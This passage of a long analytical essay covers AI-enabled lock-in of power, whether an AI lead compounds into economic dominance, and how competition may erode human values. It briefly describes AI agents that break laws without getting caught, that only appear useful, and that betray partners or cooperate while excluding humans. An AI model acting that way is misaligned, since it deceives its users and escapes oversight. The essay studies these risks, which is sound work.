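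They are closer to Hanson than this suggests. Their strongest claims are about an institution that is already dominant, and Hanson too worries about a world government with no rivals. Most of their remedies for drift also have drawbacks, since an institution that employed several supervisors for every engineer, or banned whole fields of research, might fall behind a less careful competitor. The remaining dispute is over how likely anyone is to become that dominant, and whether a mind can keep learning without changing its values. The experiments so far do not settle the question about learning, but they give some support to Hanson's doubts.

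### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could come to rule permanently even if it lacked the technology to do so when it took power. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably stay in office for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty likely, and those twenty to make another forty likely. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment might therefore come well before anyone could build an institution that could last a million years.

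Such a government could last a surprisingly long time. Suppose its first term is ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term. It would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty, or about 10.5 million years. But it would almost certainly fall in the end. To have a good chance of lasting for ever, it would have to keep reducing the risk per term. If the risk began at 10 per cent and halved each term, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

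Past rulers have not managed this. They too used their power to extend their rule, but their methods improved slowly while they aged and their supporters grew restless. MacAskill expects AI to improve these methods much faster. He even thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have succeeded. Their constitution has preserved liberal values in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States now wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces, the founders will have shaped the very long-run future.

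Rulers would also have strong reasons to try to stop change. MacAskill's historical examples include Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. People who aren't fanatics might also want to fix the future. Liberals and fascists, for example, might each think it reckless to leave open the possibility of the other taking over. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI sped up politics and invention, people might live through several centuries' worth of wars and upheavals, and would want stability simply to survive. Once they had paid for the inspectors and the enforcement, making the arrangement last a thousand times longer might cost little more.

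MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. For example, if the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with equal chances, the variance falls by a third when events change the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as one country's rise to world dominance. He based the figure on personal judgement, not a formal model. Even if he is right, two-thirds of the variance would remain at the end of the century.

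Continued change does not guarantee an open future either. Karnofsky, who stresses that he is far from confident about any of this, distinguishes a world that rulers have locked in from one in which competition never ends but predictably leads the hardest-working and most aggressive beings to take over most of the galaxy. He hopes that a third kind of world is possible, whose future remains free and unpredictable. That world might need permanent rules to prevent the other two. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, since people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open to change.

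Formation Research has looked for technical ways to loosen a lock-in after it happens. It suggests adding random noise to the weights of a ruling AI, or building in regular restarts. Noise would make the AI worse at everything, including its useful work. A restart would interrupt the AI's rule and might give opponents a chance to act. But if they were not ready, it would also restore the AI's original goals, and Finnveden and colleagues would use resets for this purpose.

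## Whether a small lead grows into dominance

An actor that wanted to stop change would first have to become dominant, and war is only one way to do that. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers a peaceful way in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The country that led in AI might grow until every other economy was tiny beside its own, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

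### Growth that depends on size

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling their output about every thirty years. When growth is exponential, a large country grows no faster than a small one, so the ratio between them never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both keep doubling every thirty years, it still will be in a thousand years.

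Davidson expects AI to change this. If AI and robots did all the work, a country could use its extra output to build more of these workers, which would then produce still more output. The growth rate would rise as the economy grew. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

He uses a simple equation for a country's output *Y* after *t* years:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

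*Y*₀ is output at the start, and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate equals *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

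At the start, the larger country grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. By year 45 the rates are 20 per cent and 1.8 per cent. In year 50 the larger country's output would be infinite, so the equation must stop describing any real economy before then.

The smaller country follows the same growth path as the larger one, fifty years behind. It reaches an output of 2, where the larger one began, in year 50. So even an enormous lead in output may be temporary, because the larger country will reach the limits of technology first and stop growing, and the smaller one can then catch up. Davidson accepts this except where the leader has already taken something that others cannot get back, such as the resources of space.

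Davidson thinks output would also have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He finds it plausible that both AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

In the equation, each country grows alone. But if the United States and Britain trade extensively, each uses what the other makes, so growth speeds up with the size of their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the others' combined economy would start three times as large as that of the United States. With starting outputs of 3 and 1 and the same *k*, it would be nine times as large after 25 years.

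A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest by refusing to trade. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. He presumably means that the ratio of American output to everyone else's would rise eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times America's 25 per cent share would be 200 per cent. China might pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

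Even a country with most of the world's output could not make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and many suppliers in other countries. If trade stopped suddenly, the leader would have to rediscover much of what those companies know. Davidson replies that other countries would suffer too. If every country's output fell by two thirds, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got terms that preserved its lead. If output was doubling every year, a few slow months would do it little harm.

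This reply depends on the losses being about equal. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output. If its output falls to a third of its former level while everyone else's falls only to two-thirds, it is left with 20 per cent of the original world total against their 27, and they can now outgrow it. A leader that specialised in AI software might well lose more than countries that still had the factories.

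### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. AI companies already copy one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by using and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, a single graph of how performance rose with extra computing made such systems much easier to reproduce. Selling access to a model also lets rivals train on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

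The leader's own companies would spread its technology for profit. Most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States. An American company with superhuman AI could earn a great deal by selling its services to German manufacturers and telling their workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. The robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for this business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese AI.

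So the leader would need an unusually determined government. Davidson suggests two ways this might happen. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI to run the state and the economy, and block every sale that would help foreigners catch up. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries, going further than their current export controls on AI chips.

Kokotajlo replied that diffusion might be too slow to matter. Leaks, spying and the study of rivals' products all move at human speed, while AI would make the leader's research much faster. If foreign engineers needed six months to reverse-engineer a new machine and build their own, a leader advancing at 100 times the normal speed would make fifty years of ordinary progress in that time, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it. He also expects leaks to become rarer, because no human employees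 would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a research team made up of AI systems. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying by about as much, since a copier does the same kind of work with better clues. He also suspects that sales and publications spread far more technology than spies do. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up that much if the followers' AI were about as good as the leader's, but he was imagining followers whose AI was months behind. If their AI sped up copying only tenfold, the six months of work would take about 18 days, during which the leader would make another five years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace.

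They came to disagree mainly about how long physical industry would take to change. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to slow down eventually, after which everyone would have AI of similar quality. If factories and robots then took many years to spread across the world, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial changes to overlap, and industry to grow so fast that the leader would already have more than half of the economy that mattered. Nobody has built a robot factory that can double itself in a few months, so there is little evidence on either side.

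### What the allies would fear

An alliance that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven such rounds, only two people would remain in the alliance. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join in the first round.

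Davidson doubts that this fear would always stop an alliance from breaking with the outsiders. People join coups even though coups make later coups more likely. The members might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group among them could use to justify another split, or they might use AI to make binding promises never to split. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other. He finds the arguments about ideology and government the most persuasive. The government argument applies only to a country that can pass half of world output without allies, and no country can do that today.

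### One company against the world

Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow everyone else, and finds it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals do, then buying up most of the world's AI chips, winning favourable regulation or sabotaging the competition. Then, before a rival caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined.

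The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far more than any company could buy. Davidson supposes that the company gets hold of $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. Its capital would then have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson originally bet against a company growing from $1 trillion to more than $400 trillion, because he expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $256 trillion after eight years and would need more than eight and a half to pass $400 trillion. He later added a note saying he should have considered the much more capable AI that might exist after a software intelligence explosion, which made him think the company's success was more plausible.

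A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors. But other companies could refuse to help it. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits, because it could instead wait a few months and sell its knowledge to the next company to build equally good AI. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent company could get around ASML by hiring its staff or buying from its suppliers. The company's own government would have strong reasons to intervene, since so much industry could quickly produce weapons.

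### The RAND model

Davidson's equation has only one feedback, from size to growth. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND Corporation, 2026) models several feedbacks and examines when they would outweigh copying. Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance by its own efforts. This advantage would not by itself give the leader military control.

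The model has a leader and a follower, and the leader gets a temporary head start. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it. Both are logarithms, so equal steps mean equal ratios. Once the head start is over, and if both sides have enough chips, the gaps change each year at these rates:

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

The number β measures how much using AI improves a bloc's AI, and ρ measures how much improving the AI widens its use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would each grow or shrink on their own. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. A value of −0.14 halves the gap every five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps to build still better AI, so a lead in quality grows even without wider use.

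A lead fades only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is larger than βρ. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would have closed on its own. A leader that was 10 per cent ahead would be about 21 per cent ahead after seven years and 46 per cent ahead after fourteen. A lead can therefore compound without an intelligence explosion, despite steady copying.

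Chips and data centres create another feedback loop. A shortage of them limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which at first helps the follower. But the richer bloc can spend more on new ones, use its AI more, learn more from that use and become richer still. Sytsma calls this a moat because the shortage that slows the leader may keep a poorer follower out altogether.

He ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen numbers, for head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. In half the runs investment responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half it responded slowly. The lead died away in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, whatever the head start. With a three-month head start, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 46 per cent of the runs with fast investment and 39 per cent of those with slow investment. With a 24-month head start, the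 figures were 62 and 58 per cent. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer at the end.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five runs out of eight a lead in technology reinforced itself by assumption. He got the upper limit from an estimate that automated research could make AI software progress about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of that progress matters for the wider economy and a quarter of the speedup survives copying. Different guesses would have given a very different limit. Sytsma had no data for β or ρ and let each take any value from 0 to 1, so βρ averages 0.25. The ranges therefore favour divergence even when λ₁ is negative, because λ₁λ₂ can then be at most about 0.11. He does not offer the results as forecasts.

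The runs are more useful for comparing causes. Of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. In the other 82, the main cause was investment in hardware in 80 and learning from use in two. Gaps driven by self-improving technology took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold, and gaps with other causes took longer.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich before trying to stop it. A moderate package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and research prevented a hundredfold gap in only 6 per cent of the runs with self-improving technology, compared with 68 per cent of the other runs, of which there were very few. Restrictions on the leader's sales to third countries did much less. Acting earlier generally worked better, and strong early restrictions stopped about a quarter of the gaps driven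 by self-improving technology.

Sytsma's model probably makes dominance look too easy because of what it omits. The follower cannot form an alliance, and its catch-up does not speed up as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap would tend to become very large but finite instead of growing for ever. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, that its builders can control it, and that the two blocs do not trade goods. Trade is the main channel through which Davidson expects technology to spread.

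### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Sytsma's results make the sign of λ₁ very important, and the evidence on it in late 2026 is mixed. METR, which tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human and still be completed by the model 50% of the time. METR earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised figures, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

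The predicted slowdown had not happened, but the doubling time was not shrinking either, and it would have to shrink for a lead to compound.

Another measure did speed up sharply. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it goes through the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI's models did much of the research behind this change, it may be an early sign of a lead that compounds.

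The forum writer gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw thinks OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. This fits gw's account well. If OpenAI is making up for lost time, the steep fall should later level off, so another year of figures should help to separate the two explanations.

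Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Two broader capability indexes did not break from their earlier trends when OpenAI's loss did, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how well they use long outputs.

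METR (2026) explains why AI's contribution to AI research is hard to measure. Companies tend to report the cases where AI helped, and nobody knows what people would have achieved without it. Researchers can look at whether capabilities improve faster overall, but then they have to subtract the effects of human work and larger computers. Faster progress also shows up only after someone has trained the better model, so outsiders might not notice a compounding lead until months after it began.

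Christiano's suspicion that larger computers have made past research look more productive than it was applies particularly to improvements that help larger training runs more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a change in design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion only slightly, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months at nearly the same scale. But it would matter a great deal to a follower that stole the design and had only a small computer, because its efficiency would rise by 10 per cent where the leader's had risen by 300 per cent.

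### How quickly rivals catch up

The history of the leading companies gives more support to catch-up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of notes begun in 2024 and still growing, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI.

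If AI had been speeding up its own development throughout, OpenAI's lead should have grown. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that both companies may have made the same improvement, Anthropic a year or so later. Each company's progress was also fairly steady before and after its one change of speed. On this reading, OpenAI's head start gave it an advantage only until a competitor adopted the same kind of training.

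Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help its staff write code. If they are right, the same rise in its scores is evidence of compounding, and Anthropic might keep its lead. The forum writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data on Anthropic and suspects a combination of a single jump, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and progress 1.63 times as fast afterwards. This combination fits the data quite well. The jump could come from building a bigger model, which a rival with enough money could also do. Only the faster progress afterwards would suggest that Anthropic's models were helping to improve their successors.

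Whether a lead grows can also depend on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was a set of coding problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such problems. A company's lead could therefore grow on the tasks it trains for while it has hardly any lead elsewhere, and a rival could close the gap by training on the same tasks.

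Gaps between countries and between types of model are harder to measure. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models, which are American. If they were six months behind and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the leaders' time horizon would be about 3.2 times as long. That is far too small a lead for the dominance Davidson describes. But this compares only released models. OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model better than any it has released, so the leaders' real advantage is probably larger.

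The leading companies might also agree to let others catch up. Pachocki proposes common limits, based partly on loss, that no company would pass until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He admits that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomes shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into that stage, or spend the wait finding better training methods. Its rivals would then catch up in loss while their models fell further behind in capability.

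## What competition does to values while many powers remain

If no power becomes dominant, rivals will go on competing, and the competition may change what they want. It may also move resources between those who want different things. Either effect would shape any unified AI that formed later, because a merger can combine only the values that those with power still hold at the time. If nobody with bargaining power still cares about music or animals, even a perfectly fair merger will leave them out.

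### Working more and enjoying less

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could remove nearly everything people value without a war or a disaster. Both involve human minds copied into computers. In one, these minds hire specialist programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually their decisions about how to live. A mind that insists on doing all this itself is less efficient and loses business to rivals that don't. The economy might end up immensely rich but with no conscious beings left to enjoy it. In the other, the workers stay conscious but never stop working, because jokes, friendship and dancing take up time and no longer help anyone compete.

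People can afford such pleasures today partly because they do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom points out that a man trying to do that would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and few men do. Human reproduction is also slow, so the economy has long grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen. A digital mind could copy itself almost instantly, and Bostrom thinks their population could double within days. If nothing limited copying, incomes would fall until most minds could barely pay for the computers they ran on, and the minds most eager to copy themselves would soon be the majority.

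Art and play might survive as ways for minds to show off their abilities, as the peacock's tail has survived as a display. Bostrom doubts this, because an auditor could inspect a digital mind directly and certify its abilities, much as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. He does not predict either scenario. He sees no strong reason to believe either that evolution leads to such outcomes by default or that it doesn't, so he thinks nobody should trust it to lead somewhere good.

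Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, finds the same danger in much of human life and calls it a multipolar trap. Several parties compete for one thing, and each can get ahead by sacrificing something else it values. Once one does, the others have to follow or lose. They may all end up in the same relative positions as before, but without what they sacrificed. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", an agent devoted to human values and strong enough to end such contests, which would make it a singleton.

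In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. This requires only that members of a population differ, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already meet these conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can and can also profit from undetected lawbreaking, so it will tend to win customers. He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so a population might change beyond recognition in far less than a human lifetime.

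Hendrycks's argument is weaker where buyers can see what they are getting. Farmers have bred dogs to be loyal, and a company is unlikely to keep paying for an agent that steals from it. Hendrycks accepts that useful AI systems will spread, but points out that so will systems that only appear useful. The danger is therefore greatest when customers cannot detect the harm, or when it falls on somebody else.

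### How fast a small sacrifice adds up

Suppose one group of AI systems reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. Another spends a little on human welfare and grows by 9.5 per cent. If the second group starts with 99 per cent of all resources, the two draw level after

ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.095) ≈ 1,009 years.

If the groups grow by 100 and 95 per cent a year, it takes about 181 years. The second group gives up a twentieth of its growth in both cases, but a faster economy has more growth, and so more selection, each year.

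| Years | Second group's share, at 10 and 9.5 per cent | Second group's share, at 100 and 95 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 88.7% |
| 200 | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 500 | 91.0% | 0.03% |

If the powers united within the first fifty years, the second group would keep nearly all its share in either economy. After 500 years, it would still have most of its share in the slower economy but almost none in the faster one.

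However, no economy could grow like this for long enough. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew in step with these economies, it would reach the Sun's entire output after about 340 years in the slower case and 46 in the faster one. In both cases, the second group would still have more than 95 per cent of the total at that point. After that, a group confined to the solar system could expand only by taking what others already owned, and its success would depend on how well owners could defend their property.

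If protecting human welfare instead halved the second group's growth, to 5 per cent a year against 10, the groups would draw level much sooner, in 99 years. How much competition erodes a value therefore depends mainly on how much growth a group gives up to keep it.

### Copying the winner and spending later

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an agent does to gain influence, an agent with different values and similar resources could do the same. If so, holding a particular value need put an agent at almost no disadvantage while the competition lasts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, with an AI that wants to maximise happiness and another that wants only paperclips. Both would gather resources in the same way, and would behave differently only when they used them. If everyone could copy everyone else like this,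 groups that began with 99 per cent of the world's resources should expect to finish with about 99 per cent.

People have to eat, so they cannot postpone every expense, but the cost of feeding them need not grow with the economy. Suppose the second group in the example starts with 99 units and spends 0.495 of a unit on people in the first year, which reduces its growth that year to 9.5 per cent. If it spends the same amount every later year, instead of a fixed fraction of its growth, its share of the total will never fall below 98.9 per cent. It loses its lead only if people want their standard of living to rise as fast as the economy does.

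The argument assumes that people can build AI systems that serve their values as effectively as other systems serve other values. Carlsmith distinguishes who does the work from whose values it serves. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't do the guarding themselves, but the guard protects what they care about. He is sure that humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all work, but the AI systems that do it could still serve human values if engineers learn to give AI the goals they intend.

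Even then, Carlsmith thinks some values might be at a disadvantage. His worst case is agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Nobody who wanted the galaxy for anything else could copy that strategy without destroying what they were competing for. Even the paperclip maker would rather agree to slow down, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn the resources.

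For this reason Carlsmith distinguishes locusts from ordinary arms races, a distinction he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not make clearly enough. Two states that build up weapons out of fear would both be better off if they stopped, so better ways of making binding promises could help them stop. No promise could settle a conflict with locusts, so the other powers would have to prevent locusts from arising or becoming powerful.

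He also lists more ordinary handicaps. An agent that refuses to lie cannot copy the strategy of one that lies, and an agent that must protect fragile human bodies is open to threats that would not work on a machine. Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle ones. An agent that checks whether its strategy causes suffering may fall behind one that doesn't. Threats can also give a minority power that the majority cannot copy. A group with 1 per cent of resources and little to lose might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. A majority that can unite to stop a dangerous minority, however, does not need to copy it.

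Stopping competition from eroding values would require authority over the competitors. Bostrom suggests taxing the most ruthlessly efficient kinds of mind and subsidising those that enjoy life. But he argues that only a singleton could keep such a policy going, because a country that adopted it alone would fall behind countries that did not. Countries that expected this might drop the policy well before anyone overtook them. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least against locusts, but he shares Hanson's fear of any authority strong enough to impose them.

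### People whom nobody needs

Strategy-stealing protects people in proportion to what they own, and most people own little. They have influence mainly because others need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need has kept economies and governments roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could remove the need even if no AI system seeks power.

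In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, the wages disappear, and companies that insist on human staff or oversight lose to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on states, which have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

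Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems can pass ideas to one another, an idea harmful to people could spread without any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, fairly harmless example in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

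Using one institution to correct another can make things worse. For example, if the state supported everyone with money from AI companies, citizens would have an income but would depend on a government that no longer relied on them.

In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards zero. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. Even the milder version would be enough to leave people out of a later merger, because they could be healthy, entertained and free to vote and still have nothing the merging powers needed.

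One objection is that loyal and very capable AI advisers would warn people of all this in time for them to act. People might invest early, or vote to share out the ownership of AI companies while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a system can follow its owner's instructions faithfully while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want. That is plausible where each person gains by doing something that harms everyone a little, but it would be an unusual failure if the advisers never arranged a remedy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that such accounts assume, often without saying so, that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt.

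### Where human values came from

Optimists reply that competition produced the values pessimists expect it to destroy. Human beings came out of billions of years of harsh selection, and they are capable of kindness. Cooperation is a very effective way to compete, since a group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another. Friendship and love help people cooperate, and anger makes them punish cheats. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as duty and justice, and taught them to children. Liberalism spread partly because people of different religions could trade and work together under it.

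Competition doesn't always make competitors alike. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet there are thousands of species. When one species becomes very common, parasites and rivals that specialise in exploiting it do well, and its advantage shrinks. A population of AI systems might stay diverse for the same reason.

But selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, and AI could break some of them. The parties need roughly equal power, because an agent that can defeat all the others together doesn't need to treat them well. An agent that is only stronger than any one of them still has to worry about coalitions. The parties also need gains from trade. People want many things at different times, so they can nearly always find something to exchange. But an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples might have little to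 offer each other beyond peace.

Cooperation also depends on memory and reputation, so that cheats suffer for it later, and on enough communication to make agreements. AI systems should be better than people at both. They might also be much better at policing, if they can read one another's code and catch a lie before anyone acts on it. Everyone would then be honest without needing to value honesty.

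The last condition is limited computation. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out every consequence of each theft. A mind able to do so would not need the rule. It might cooperate for a million years, then betray its partner on the first day that betrayal benefited it. Such betrayal may not require superintelligence, since even ordinary minds drop habits that stop being useful. It isn't clear that competition among AI systems would produce friends in the usual sense, who stay when they have nothing to gain.

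AI systems could also cooperate without including people. Hendrycks expects them to trade favours with one another, but thinks humans would soon have nothing to offer them, much as ravens have little to offer humans. This is the most serious weakness in the optimistic reply. Human kindness developed mostly among people of similar strength, and the way people treat farm animals suggests that it extends much less to creatures that cannot retaliate.

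Still, even a world of locusts might contain something worthwhile. They would need high intelligence to build spaceships and outwit one another, and Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether any mind that can model itself is conscious. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that his pessimism depends on assuming that agents are completely selfish, and that niceness would win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. The second group in the growth example is about that generous, since it gives up a twentieth of its growth. It loses ground, but so slowly that it may still have most of its share when a merger happens.

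### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers can now observe which habits spread when many language models interact. One experiment used the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, each proposes a name for something, and they succeed if the names match. The whole population came to use one name, although nobody was in charge. It settled on some names more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had begun with no preference. A small group that kept proposing another name could overturn the convention.

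Critics objected that the models might have read about this game in their training data, and that the rules made the result trivial because agents discard other names after a success. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the rule is a standard part of the game and that the interesting findings were the shared bias and the power of small minorities. If powerful AI systems behaved similarly, a population could end up with preferences none of its members started with. But agreeing on a name requires no sacrifice, unlike most values worth worrying about.

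Policing cheats takes effort, but language models seem able to invent ways of doing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a simulation whose agents differed in boldness and vengefulness. By talking to one another, they developed metanorms, which are rules about enforcing rules, such as punishing anyone who lets a cheat go free. This supports the optimistic account only a little, because the models learned from human writing, which is full of such rules, and may have been repeating human morality rather than discovering it.

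Selection gives less consistent results. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which each could give up some of its resources to benefit another. After each round, the more successful half survived and passed on advice to new agents. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that cooperation could rise or fall in this design even if success made no difference to who survived, because new agents might change the strategies they inherit in a particular direction. Its market experiment therefore includes a comparison group without selection. It also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they cannot plan around them.

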